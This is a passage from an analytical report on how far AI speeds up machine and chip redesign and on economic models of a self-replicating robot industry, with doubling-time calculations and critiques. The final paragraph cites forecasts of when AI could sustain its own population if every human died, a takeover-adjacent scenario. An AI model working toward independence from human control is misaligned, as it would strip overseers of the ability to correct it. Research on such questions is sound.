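In October 2026, Unitree, another Chinese maker of humanoids, announced that it is developing an AI system to let its robots improve without any input from human engineers, according to TechRadar, which cites the South China Morning Post. This plan is more relevant to recursion than UBTech's claim, which concerns robots carrying parts rather than improving themselves.

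The description suggests a change in software. Such a system might let robots practise, judge their own attempts and retrain, as the block-pushing robots did between visits from their operator. It might also let an AI model rewrite the training code, as the coding agents did in ENPIRE. Neither would give a robot stronger motors or a better hand, so the name "self-evolving" could mislead people into thinking that the robots' bodies change from one generation to the next.

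Removing the engineers would still be a considerable achievement. On Zhou and colleagues' scale, it roughly separates L0 from the higher levels. A robot in a customer's warehouse would meet situations no laboratory had prepared for, so it would need a better success check than the ones that mistook a wrong drawer for the right one. Unitree could demonstrate the basic claim by leaving a group of robots alone for a month, with the software frozen on half of them, and then giving both halves tasks that neither had seen. Demonstrating recursion would also require a matched comparison.

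Tesla has a related plan that involves more people. It collects driving data from customers' cars but has no comparable fleet of robots, so it intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". This would be large-scale learned adaptation. At 500 robots a week, the factory would spend 20 to 40 weeks making robots for training. Engineers might well learn from the practice which fingers wear out first and which gears fail. They would then have to redesign those parts, change the tooling and get new parts from suppliers, and the robots' practice does not speed up any of those steps.

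## Industrial cases: how far AI shortens the redesign of machines

Engineers used machines to make better machines long before robots existed. The clearest early example is the machine tool, which cuts metal parts for machines, including other machine tools.

### Machine tools that made better machine tools

A lathe turns a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and its accuracy depends on its own screws and slides. Hackaday's *The Precision Upon Which Civilizations Are Built* (2018) describes how eighteenth-century inventors had to make the first precise machine tools without precise tools to make them with. They succeeded because a well-designed tool can make a part more precise than the tool itself. For example, a long nut on a screw touches many threads at once, so the flaws in individual threads partly cancel out.

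Workers can also make flat metal plates by hand, rubbing three together in pairs and scraping away the high spots until every pair fits. The third plate is needed because two can fit each other perfectly even if one bulges and the other is hollow. A flat plate then serves as a reference for making straighter slides, which guide the cutting tool more accurately.

Henry Maudslay's engineering works in London made a lathe that could cut to within several thousandths of an inch, according to The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800*. Grace's Guide, a reference on British industrial history, dates what seems to be the same lathe to about 1828, when the toolmaker Joseph Whitworth worked there, and reports that the works kept using such lathes until 1885. Maudslay's screw-cutting lathes used gears to link the tool's movement to the turning of the workpiece, so they cut regular threads.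 Those screws could be used in further machines.

A more accurate lathe made it easier to build an even more accurate one, but people did the redesigning. They measured the parts, decided what was wrong with the old lathe and drew the new one. They also took what they had learned with them when they left. Richard Roberts, for example, developed his own machine tools after working for Maudslay.

### New settings and new designs

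A production machine can now do some of the measuring and adjusting itself. Many 3D printers run Klipper, an open-source control program. An accelerometer on the print head records how the printer shakes at different frequencies, and the software picks settings that cancel much of the vibration. The printer can then work faster without leaving ripples on the part. This tuning doesn't make the frame stiffer, and the next printer the factory makes will have the same frame.

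If the manufacturer used those recordings to redesign the frame, they would improve the machine itself rather than its settings. LEAP 71, a Dubai company that develops software for designing machines, did something like this with rocket engines. It used the results of its first test, in June 2024, to develop a second generation of its design software, according to TCT Magazine's *LEAP71 successfully hot fire tests aerospike engine*. The lessons ranged from how easy the engine was to manufacture to where its connectors should go, and they affected later engines.

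### AlphaEvolve's change to a chip

The best-known case of AI revising the hardware it runs on comes from Google. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, May 2025) introduced a coding agent that improves programs by evolutionary search. Gemini language models propose changes, and automatic tests score them. Chip designers describe circuits in a text language called Verilog, so the agent can edit a circuit much as it edits software.

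AlphaEvolve found and removed unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit in Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for training and running AI models. Google's engineers checked that the circuit still gave the right answers, then included the change in an upcoming TPU.

This is good evidence that an AI system can make a correct improvement to an already heavily optimised chip. But Google did not say how much area or power the change saved. The standard software that turns Verilog into logic gates also made the same saving independently, so the finished chip might well have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

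A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for TPU design. It also quoted the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Google Cloud, which sells access to the tool, says the agent "accelerated the design" of the chips but doesn't say by how much. Removing bits from a circuit could slightly improve a chip without making it available any sooner.

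Google measured a 23% speedup when AlphaEvolve improved a piece of code used to train Gemini, the family of models behind the agent, and this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This implies that the code accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. Similarly, if most of a machine's redesign consists of other work, faster design can save only a limited share of the total time.

### AI chip layout and the dispute over its gains

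Before a factory can make a chip, engineers have to decide where to put its large blocks, such as memories. A poor layout needs longer wires, which can delay signals and waste power. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning and treats layout as a game. It places blocks on a grid one at a time, then receives a reward at the end based on estimated wire length, crowding and density.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that AlphaChip takes hours to produce layouts as good as, or better than, those that people spend weeks or months on. AlphaChip first trains on blocks from earlier TPUs, so it gets better at laying out new ones. This is learned adaptation in a chip-design program, not in a robot.

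Other chip researchers dispute the gains. In 2023 a team in San Diego reported that the method did not beat older ones. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), who helped create AlphaChip, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had skipped the practice stage, used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, and tested outdated kinds of chip. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without practice to approach the result it could reach in six hours with practice.

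The critics then reran their tests. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, since revised, used Google's released pre-trained model, about ten times as many collectors as before, twice the suggested amount of training and some newer chip technology. They compared AlphaChip with a commercial tool, human experts and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about accepting bad ones. These are the results for one large processor:

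| Method | Time taken | Wire length compared with the experts' layout | Total signal delay beyond the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 64 hours | 28% more | 1,487 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 11 hours | 12% more | 3,013 ns |
| Commercial tool | 20 minutes | 11% less | 356 ns |
| Human experts | Under 12 hours | – | 322 ns |

This was one of AlphaChip's worse results, and it came from an older chip technology. AlphaChip produced less excess delay than annealing in six of nine test cases, but annealing produced shorter wires in seven. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs. Cheng and colleagues also estimate that AlphaChip would have run about 2.6 times as fast on Google's own computers.

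These tests make it hard to believe that AlphaChip is better than other methods in general, but they do not show that it was useless for TPUs, the chips it was trained on. Goldie and colleagues report a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. Outsiders can't repeat that comparison, because Google has not released all the necessary code and data. Google's TPU engineers used more of AlphaChip's layouts over time, and they had good reason to reject bad ones.

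The baseline of "weeks or months" is also doubtful. The experts in Cheng and colleagues' study needed less than 12 hours per design, although a block for a commercial chip may need many more revisions. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (April 2026) still used experts' layouts as examples for AI to learn from.

The dates of the TPUs give a better idea of whether the whole cycle got shorter. A chip "tapes out" when its finished design goes to the factory. Goldie and colleagues give these dates:

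| Chip | Tape-out | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 |

The gap between chips was 13 months both times, although AlphaChip did more of the work on each new chip. Perhaps the gap would have grown without AlphaChip because the chips were getting harder to design. Teams may also have worked on several chips at once, which would make the gap a poor measure of how long each one took. But these dates provide no evidence that faster layout made the next chip arrive sooner. Google did not offer the v5e to cloud customers until August 2023, three years after its tape-out.

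Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence. According to The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026), it aims to build a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips produce better AI, but it has not yet done so. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the design time for a leading-edge chip at 18 to 36 months. As an investor in the company, Sequoia has an interest in making the present process look slow, but if the figure is roughly right, there is a lot of design time to save.

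### Rocket engines from LEAP 71

LEAP 71's design program, Noyron, takes a specification, such as the required thrust and fuel, and generates an engine ready for 3D printing. A partner, Fraunhofer ILT, calls the result "AI-authored". Unlike the language models discussed so far, Noyron uses physics, engineering rules and manufacturing limits that its developers encoded in the program, so people directly supplied much of its design skill.

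Airborne Engineering's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* confirms that the first engine ran at its test site with 5 kN of thrust, about enough to lift half a tonne. LEAP 71 later tested two 20 kN engines that burn methane, and TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines* reports that both went from specification to first firing in under three weeks. One had an ordinary bell-shaped nozzle and ran steadily at its intended thrust. The other was an aerospike, which has a central spike instead of a bell. It reached full pressure, but start-up problems limited it to one burn.

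The three-week figure is LEAP 71's own. *LEAP 71 Successfully Tests Two Fully 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines* contrasts it with the many months or even years that traditional programmes can take, but doesn't name a comparable engine. The Exploration Company (2026) began developing a 15 kN methane engine in 2022 and reached system-level firings in early 2026. The projects can only be roughly compared, although LEAP 71 looks dozens of times faster. The Exploration Company's engine has electric pumps and has to land a vehicle on the Moon and then restart. The company also fired it 26 times in seven weeks, and a first firing comes near the beginning of that sort of testing.

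People and partner companies also did most of the physical work. For an earlier 5 kN aerospike, Aconity3D printed the engine, Fraunhofer heat-treated it, and the University of Sheffield helped prepare and test it. LEAP 71's speed is probably due in large part to printing as well as to Noyron, since an engine printed in one piece doesn't need moulds or hundreds of separate parts.

Bigger engines take longer. The company's 200 kN aerospike took 289 hours, or 12 days, to print, according to 3D ADEPT's *A 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* (2026). That is more than half of the three weeks the smaller engines took altogether. The company's customer, Aspire Space (2026), announced in March that the engine was complete and would be fired later in the year, so the steps between printing and firing would take months. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks* gives a target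 of 2029 for a 2,000 kN engine.

LEAP 71 comes closer than the chip projects to a loop of designing, building, testing and redesigning. It has fired a new engine about every four weeks on average for 18 months, and its chief executive says its kerosene engines now work first time. If so, its design software, Noyron, has probably improved. Comparing matched engines designed by Noyron's first and second versions could test that, but even if the second version's engines performed better, people would have made the revisions to the software.

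### Other claims from 2026

Other companies have announced even larger time savings. AZoRobotics' *BWI Group Develops AI Tool Cutting Suspension Development Time* (2026) relays a parts maker's claim that AI has cut the development of a vehicle suspension from weeks to about an hour. An hour is too short to build and road-test a suspension, so the claim presumably covers only computer work. *Nvidia-Backed Robot Platform Says AI Wrote 80% Of Its Code* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that General Robotics has cut the time to train robots by 99%. That would be a large gain in software, but it would not change the robot's body.

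Substrate, an American start-up, is developing lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon to make chips. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made Substrate's simulations several times faster, so the company can run much larger ones. Better simulations could lead to a better machine, but faster ones don't necessarily shorten the time it takes to build it. None of these announcements gives the time a full redesign took before and after AI was introduced.

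*How AI-Driven Design Tools Are Missing the Mechanical Reality of Robotics* (2026), by the engineer Santosh Yadav, argues that motion, variation and manufacturing still expose the limits of AI-generated designs for robots. A design program can easily miss, for example, how small variations in parts add up. If ten parts in a row can each be 0.05 mm too long, the last one can be half a millimetre out of place, which is enough to jam a pin even though every part passed inspection.

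### How long a redesign takes

Designing is only one of the stages between an old machine and a new one:

| Stage | For a new robot arm | What tends to limit the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Decide what to fix or add | Evidence from the old arm in use |
| Design | Choose parts, shapes and circuits | Engineers' time |
| Simulation | Check loads and movements | Computing, and doubts about the simulator |
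| Prototype | Make and assemble a few arms | Machining and delivery of parts |
| Testing | Run them until something fails | Wear, which takes time to appear |
| Suppliers | Arrange thousands of sets of parts | Suppliers' capacity and checks |
| Tooling | Make moulds and fixtures | Toolmakers' queues and trial runs |
| Certification | Show that the arm is safe | Required tests and outside reviewers |
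| Production ramp | Go from a few arms to many | Faults that only appear in quantity |

The cases above mostly concern the second and third rows. The work in the later rows can take a long time even for a single improved part. CFM International (2026), a jet engine maker unconnected with LEAP 71, announced in July 2026 that regulators had certified a more durable set of turbine parts. It expected to switch production over fully in early 2027, about half a year after the design was finished and approved.

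Launch dates give a rough measure of the redesign cycle for whole robots. Figure showed its first humanoid in March 2023, its second in August 2024 and its third in October 2025, gaps of 17 and 14 months. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of light industrial arms, began selling its first arm at the end of 2008 and launched new generations in mid-2014 and mid-2018, gaps of about five and a half and four years. The gap between launches equals the redesign cycle only if each generation spends about as long in development as the last.

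Figure's cycle is much shorter, but factors other than AI could explain this. A start-up with few customers can abandon its old design whenever it likes, while a company with thousands of arms in factories has to keep supplying parts and support for them. Figure's second gap was three months shorter than its first, but in the meantime the company had grown and learned how to build a humanoid. The dates alone are not enough to distinguish those effects from any help its engineers had from AI. To measure AI's effect, a company would have to record the hours and weeks spent on each stage, with and without the new tools, for machines of similar difficulty.

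### The bottleneck calculation

In a hypothetical 24-month cycle for redesigning a robot, design work takes 12 months. If AI cuts that work to one month and nothing else changes, the cycle falls to 13 months. New robots then appear only about 1.8 times as often, even though design is 12 times as fast.

In general, if design takes up a share f of the cycle and AI makes it s times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole cycle = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

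Here f is 0.5 and s is 12, which gives a speed-up of 1.85. The speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 2 here, however large s becomes. If design had taken only six of the 24 months, making it twelve times faster would shorten the cycle to 18.5 months, a speed-up of 1.3.

A 1.8-fold speedup would still be worth having. In ten years the company could complete nine generations instead of five. If each were 10% better than the last, the final robot would be about 2.4 times as good as the original, compared with 1.6 times under the old cycle.

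Recursion would shorten the cycle much less. Suppose the new robots somehow help make an AI designer that is twice as fast again. Design time would fall from a month to two weeks, and the whole cycle from 13 months to 12.5, a gain of 4%. Another doubling would gain about 2%. A designer that kept improving at this rate would hardly affect how often new robots appeared unless it also shortened the other stages.

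The main weakness of this calculation is that it treats the other 12 months as fixed, which assumes that a better design needs as much building and testing as a worse one. Suppose those 12 months include three rounds of prototypes and tests at two months each. If better simulation means that the first prototype usually works, two of the rounds disappear and the cycle falls from 13 months to nine. LEAP 71's claim about its kerosene engines and the improvement that RoboBuilder's agent made to its simulator both concern this kind of saving. The number of prototypes a project needs may therefore be a better sign of progress than the hours its designers save.

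### Shortening the other stages

Companies can also overlap stages. If testing takes three months and tooling takes four, a company that starts both together can finish in four months instead of seven, which shortens the cycle in the 13-month example to ten. If the tests reveal a fault in a moulded part, the company has to pay for a new mould, but it finishes no later than if it had waited for the tests to end. The main risk is the cost of replacing tooling, so overlapping works better when tooling is cheap.

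Running tests in parallel helps with some faults more than others. One arm needs 125 days to run for 3,000 hours. Ten arms can reach the same total in under two weeks, which is a good way to find faults that occur at random. But each arm has run for only 300 hours, so the test can't reveal a gear that wears out after 2,000. Engineers often speed up wear by using heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they have to know that the part would fail the same way in normal use.

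Modular parts let a company replace the gripper while keeping the rest of the arm, its suppliers and much of its safety evidence. A new set of fingers could go from drawing to use in weeks. However, the parts the company keeps eventually limit the improvement, because new parts have to fit the old mounting, power supply and cables. A gripper twice as heavy reduces the load the arm can carry, and a stronger wrist motor may need a stronger elbow.

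Software updates still need testing but skip nearly all the other stages, and they can reach every robot in use overnight. Much of the improvement customers notice may therefore arrive between hardware generations. An update can make an arm approach a hole more gently or stop it from shaking, but it cannot make a motor stronger or replace a worn gear.

Printing parts directly can remove the tooling stage, but production then ramps up more slowly. At 289 hours per engine, a printer running nonstop could make 30 of LEAP 71's large aerospikes in a year. To make 300 a year, the company would need ten such printers, which would also have to be built.

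## Economic models of a self-expanding robot industry

If LEAP 71 needed ten more printers, people in another factory would build them, using motors and steel from other factories. A company with enough money can buy more machines, but nobody can manufacture workers, so the supply of labour limits how fast industry as a whole can grow. Robots that could do all the work of making robots, including mining, generating power and building factories, would remove that limit.

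Writers on AI call the growth of a self-expanding robot industry an industrial explosion. It is a physical counterpart to Good's intelligence explosion, but it can happen without machines designing better machines, as long as each robot does enough work in its lifetime to produce more than one replacement.

### The argument and its stages

The best-known version is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, an organisation that researches the effects of advanced AI. It describes three stages, which Davidson and MacAskill also use in the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

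The expansion begins with AI directing human workers. Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses a version in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work an AI tells them to. Expert advice might let each worker produce much more, but the number of workers stays the same.

In the next stage, robots replace human manual labor, so industry can build its own workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots and robot factories could then double about once a year with today's physical technology.

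The last stage is atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. Nobody has built such machines, so much of the argument rests on biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that industry could grow as fast as a population of fruit flies if useful robots could copy themselves at the same rate. Engineers might do better than evolution, which cannot accept a large short-term disadvantage for the sake of a later benefit. But a fruit fly feeds on fruit that a tree has already made, much as von Neumann's constructor draws on a reservoir of parts, so its breeding rate is weak evidence of how fast an industry that starts from ore could grow.

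### How long a robot population takes to double

Suppose that making one robot takes 10,000 hours of robot work, including its share of the factories, mines and power plants behind it. Suppose also that a robot works 5,000 hours a year, or 57% of the time. Both figures are assumptions. Each robot then does half the work of making another every year, so N robots add 0.5N robots a year:

dN/dt = gN, where g = 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5 per year

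The solution is N(t) = N₀e^(gt), where N₀ is the number of robots at the start. The number has doubled when e^(gt) = 2, which takes

t = ln 2 / g = 0.693 / 0.5 = 1.39 years

or about 17 months. A single robot would need two years to make a copy by itself. The population doubles sooner because new robots start work as soon as they exist.

This is the best possible result for those two inputs. The robots spend every working hour on expansion, never wear out, and have full closure. Relaxing these conditions changes the answer a great deal:

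| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Half of the work goes into expansion | 0.25 | 33 months |
| A fifth of the robots wear out each year | 0.30 | 28 months |
| Both of these | 0.05 | 14 years |
| New robots start work a year after the work of making them | 0.35 | 24 months |
| The supply of imported parts grows 10% a year | Falls towards 0.10 | Rises towards 7 years |

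Low reinvestment and wear slow growth far more together than separately. With half of the work reinvested, each robot builds a quarter of a new robot a year, but a fifth of the robots wear out, so the population grows by only 5% a year. If a quarter wore out, it would not grow at all. For the population to grow, a robot has to put more than 10,000 hours into expansion before it breaks down. A robot that lasted a month could work only 720 hours, even if it never stopped.

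The row for delayed robots assumes that all the work on a robot takes place a year before it starts operating. Additions then depend on the previous year's smaller population, so g = 0.5e^(−g), which gives g ≈ 0.35.

Relying on imported parts does little to slow a robot industry's growth at first, but limits it later. Suppose 100,000 robots build more robots using motors and chips from outside suppliers, who can provide 100,000 sets a year, rising by 10% a year. The robots can use only 50,000 sets a year to begin with, so they multiply at full speed for about 21 months, until they need more sets than the suppliers can provide. After ten years there are about 1.8 million robots, compared with 14.8 million if the robots made every part themselves.

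The 10,000 hours cover much more than final assembly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, gives figures for RoboFab, a humanoid robot factory owned by the American company Agility. Agility plans to employ 500 people there, and Denain and Rivière assume the factory could make about 6,000 robots a year, 60% of its target. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is about 170 hours per robot. Final assembly would therefore take less than 2% of the assumed total, and the remaining hours would still be needed even if robots took over every job in the factory.

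### An estimate from the whole economy

Nobody has measured how many robot-hours it takes to make a robot from raw materials. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts instead from government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017, along with companion tables of each industry's buildings and equipment. Von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it produced everything it needs, including its workers.

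Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and can operate robots, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. Under these assumptions, physical output could double roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. The present economy grows far more slowly, largely because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. The United States consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and most of its investment replaces what has worn out.

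Robots and computer chips make up only a small part of output in Binder's model of an automated economy, and even a tenfold rise in their cost would have little effect on growth. The "robot doubling time" is therefore really the doubling time of the mines, steelworks, power stations and machine shops that robots depend on. The simple calculation above is also flawed because it counts everything in robot-hours. If machine tools or electricity are scarcer than labour, making robots work longer won't speed up growth much.

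It also explains why a robot could pay for itself far faster than industry could double. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. A robot working at 40% of a person's pace, the middle of the range UBTech reported for its own robots, would take 15 weeks. But the owner can spend those earnings on a second robot only if a factory has the capacity to make it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly concludes that the number of robots could double in months, funded by their own earnings. Outside investors would speed up growth further until the market was saturated, and the pace would then depend on how quickly factories could build the robots.

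Today's economy cannot immediately reach the maximum growth rate because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in about two more. The number of robots rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

All of this depends on the opening assumption. Vasco Grilo, sharing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables are good evidence of what steelworks and machine shops buy, but not of whether a robot could run one.

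### How fast people can build the first robots

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes direct growth, in which people build more robots because customers want them, from replicative growth, in which robots build robots. Production figures already show fast direct growth, which modelers would be wrong to treat as replicative.

Denain and Rivière deal almost entirely with direct growth. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, faster than the best case above. They put little weight on this trend, since few humanoids are made and most buyers want them for research or marketing. The output of four-legged robots, about 81,000 a year and doubling every ten months, is a better guide. The output of robot arms, which have helped make other arms for four decades, takes about eight years to double.

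The analysis used earlier emergencies to gauge how much a surge in demand could speed up production growth. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with government money. Across the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

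Denain and Rivière then looked for the part that would run out first and found that it is the precision reducer, a compact gearbox that trades a motor's speed for turning force. Their typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would cap production at 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all the reducers went to humanoids. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. Still, making reducers does not require anything like a chip plant, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

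Denain and Rivière conclude that if robots became able to do most manual work and demand took off at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. Their estimates leave out any help from the robots themselves, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

These estimates rest on a mixture of measurements and guesses:

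| Input | Value | Observed or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids made in 2025 | About 16,000 | Observed, but estimates vary |
| Time to build a factory | 6–12 months in China, often over 2 years in the West | Observed |
| World output of reducers | About 3 million planetary, 2 million cycloidal | Estimated from limited public data |
| What industries buy from one another | US figures for 2017 | Observed, with people doing the work |
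| Price of a capable humanoid | $30,000 | Assumed; smaller, less capable ones sell for less |
| Robots can do all industrial work | Yes | Assumed |
| Share of output reinvested | 50–100% | Assumed |
| Work needed to make a robot | 10,000 robot-hours | Assumed |
| Robot's working time | 5,000 hours a year | Assumed |

### Copies, better robots and better designers

A robot industry could grow by making more robots of the same design, by designing better robots, or by getting better at designing them, and only the last of these is recursive.

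Making more copies gives the steady exponential growth in the first calculation, provided that twice as many machines really do produce twice as much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that this is where many forecasts are fragile. A standard formula for output is

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If robots replace labour, the forecasts in effect drop L and set α to 1, so that output rises in step with capital. If α is even slightly below 1, each extra machine adds less than the one before, and the growth rate eventually falls towards zero.

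The objection is mathematically correct, because diminishing returns rule out endless exponential growth, but growth can still be fast for a long time. Suppose capital starts growing at 50% a year and α is 0.9. After ten years there is 58 times as much capital, which is nearly six doublings, compared with 148 times as much when α is 1.

Better designs raise g. If a redesign cut the work needed to build each robot from 10,000 hours to 5,000, the doubling time would fall from 17 months to just over eight. Costs in many industries also fall by a fairly regular percentage each time production doubles. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes a fall of 20% per doubling, as happened with solar power, and expects this to bring the price of a humanoid down from about $100,000 to under $10,000. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%.

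When robots build robots, such a learning curve makes each doubling of their number faster than the last. If the work needed per robot fell by 20% with every doubling, successive doublings would take about 17, 13, 11 and 9 months. The full series adds up to 83 months, so the number of robots would become infinite in just under seven years. At 5% per doubling it would take 28 years, and at 40% three and a half. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which machines and data each produce only finite growth alone but together drive output to infinity in a finite time. No factory can do this, so the equations must leave out whatever would stop the growth, such as the time concrete takes to set.

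Growth can accelerate like this without being recursive. The work per robot falls by the same 20% each time, so the industry is no better at improving its robots after ten doublings than it was after one. Suppose instead that experience made the designers better, so that three successive redesigns cut the work by 20%, 25% and 30%. The work per robot would fall to 4,200 hours, compared with 5,120 after three cuts of 20%, and the doubling time would be 7 months rather than 8.5. It would be hard to tell these two histories apart from production statistics, because cheaper steel or a bigger factory could also explain the difference. Telling them apart would take a matched comparison of the old and new design procedures.

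Denain and Rivière apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to robots that help build more robots, but this is only replication if the design stays the same. Binder explicitly assumes no new technology, so the estimated yearly doubling includes no improvement. Nobody has measured how much, if at all, a growing robot industry would improve its own design process.

### What could slow it down

Energy looks like the tightest physical limit in the early years. Electricity is the slow part of Binder's transition because power generation is already a large industry and expanding it takes a lot of equipment. *When will androids outnumber humans?* cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Its own growth model does not yet include energy as a separate limit. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the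 economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

Binder worries less about **mining**, because it accounts for only about 1% of output and there are enough minerals for a far larger economy. Because the share is so small, expensive ore would not matter much, but the time it takes to open new mines still could. If copper production can't double in a year at any price, neither can the production of motors that use copper. Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, adds that a robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile and still need a person there for the other 1%.

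*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) formalizes that last point. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, production will still need people, however much computing power there is. Binder replies that this limit would take a while to matter. If people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before labour ran short. This assumes that the freed workers have the right skills and live near the work.

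Chips are a harder case. They are a small part of costs in Binder's model, but a table with 402 industries can't show a shortage of one advanced type. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the plants might take decades, because so much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, responds that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge because chip supply already limits them. They do have that incentive, but the training may not work.

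Construction time is easier to quantify. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Ford converted a large plant in Kentucky to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Delays like these would add several months to a 17-month doubling time and make doubling every week impossible. To approach weekly doubling, industry would need to do without large factories or build them in a completely new way.

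**Demand** divides the two sides more deeply. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that production must eventually serve consumption, and that owners who spent all their income on more machines would end up with the industrial equivalent of empty cities. Binder counts physical output rather than its value, and expects rival companies and countries to keep investing to avoid falling behind. Unmet need is also large, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, although people without incomes could not pay for it. A more immediate problem is that today's robots have little to do. According to Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*, factories made more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, ten times the previous year's number, while real-world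 use rose by just 10%.

Regulation could hold back a single country, but Binder thinks the profits would tempt some country to allow the robots, and that the build-out could happen almost anywhere. That may eventually be true, but in the early years a few places would have much more influence than the argument implies, because the most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan and many suppliers of robot parts are in the same Chinese manufacturing clusters.

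Physical testing hardly slows the copying of a proven robot, but it does slow the introduction of better ones, and fast growth makes mistakes more damaging. Suppose a gear fails after two years of use. In a population that doubles every 17 months, 63% of the robots are less than two years old when the first failures appear. If the population doubles every six months, 94% are, so nearly all the robots with the bad gear are already at work but have yet to fail. Fast growth also partly reduces this problem, because a robot that only has to last for a few short doublings needs much less endurance testing. That would suit a cheap gripper better than a power station.

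### Forecasts

Forecasts of ordinary production differ greatly, partly because they estimate different things. Fortune (2026) reports projections by Bank of America, and I-Connect007 reports some by the market research firm Berg Insight.

| Source | Humanoids a year | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, in Fortune | 90,000 in 2026, 1.2 million in 2030 | None |
| Berg Insight, in I-Connect007 | 16,000 in 2026, 26 million in 2040 | None |
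| Denain and Rivière | Plausibly 5–10 million by the end of 2030 | Demand takes off at the end of 2027 |
| Todd | 1 billion, possibly within five years | Robots can replace human physical labour, and car plants convert |

Berg Insight's figure for 2026 already looks too low, unless it counts only some kinds of humanoid, because China alone reportedly shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of the year. Todd bases the estimate of a billion humanoids a year on the amount of material that the car industry handles. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. At that rate, a billion would need about 2,000. A shortage of parts such as reducers could also limit production, even if there were enough steel.

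None of these predicts explosive growth, and the number of installed industrial robots shows no sign of it. Deloitte expected that number to pass 5 million in 2025 and perhaps reach 5.5 million in 2026, a rise of about 10%.

Two forecasting questions on the prediction site Metaculus cover robot sales and prices, but not whether robots will make other robots. In *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 people gave a combined estimate of 3.47 million humanoids sold for household tasks before 2031. In the other, 112 people gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030.

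Cotra and Lee ask when AI could keep its own population growing if every human died. This would require full closure of the supply chain, from mines to chip plants. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. These are two people's judgements.

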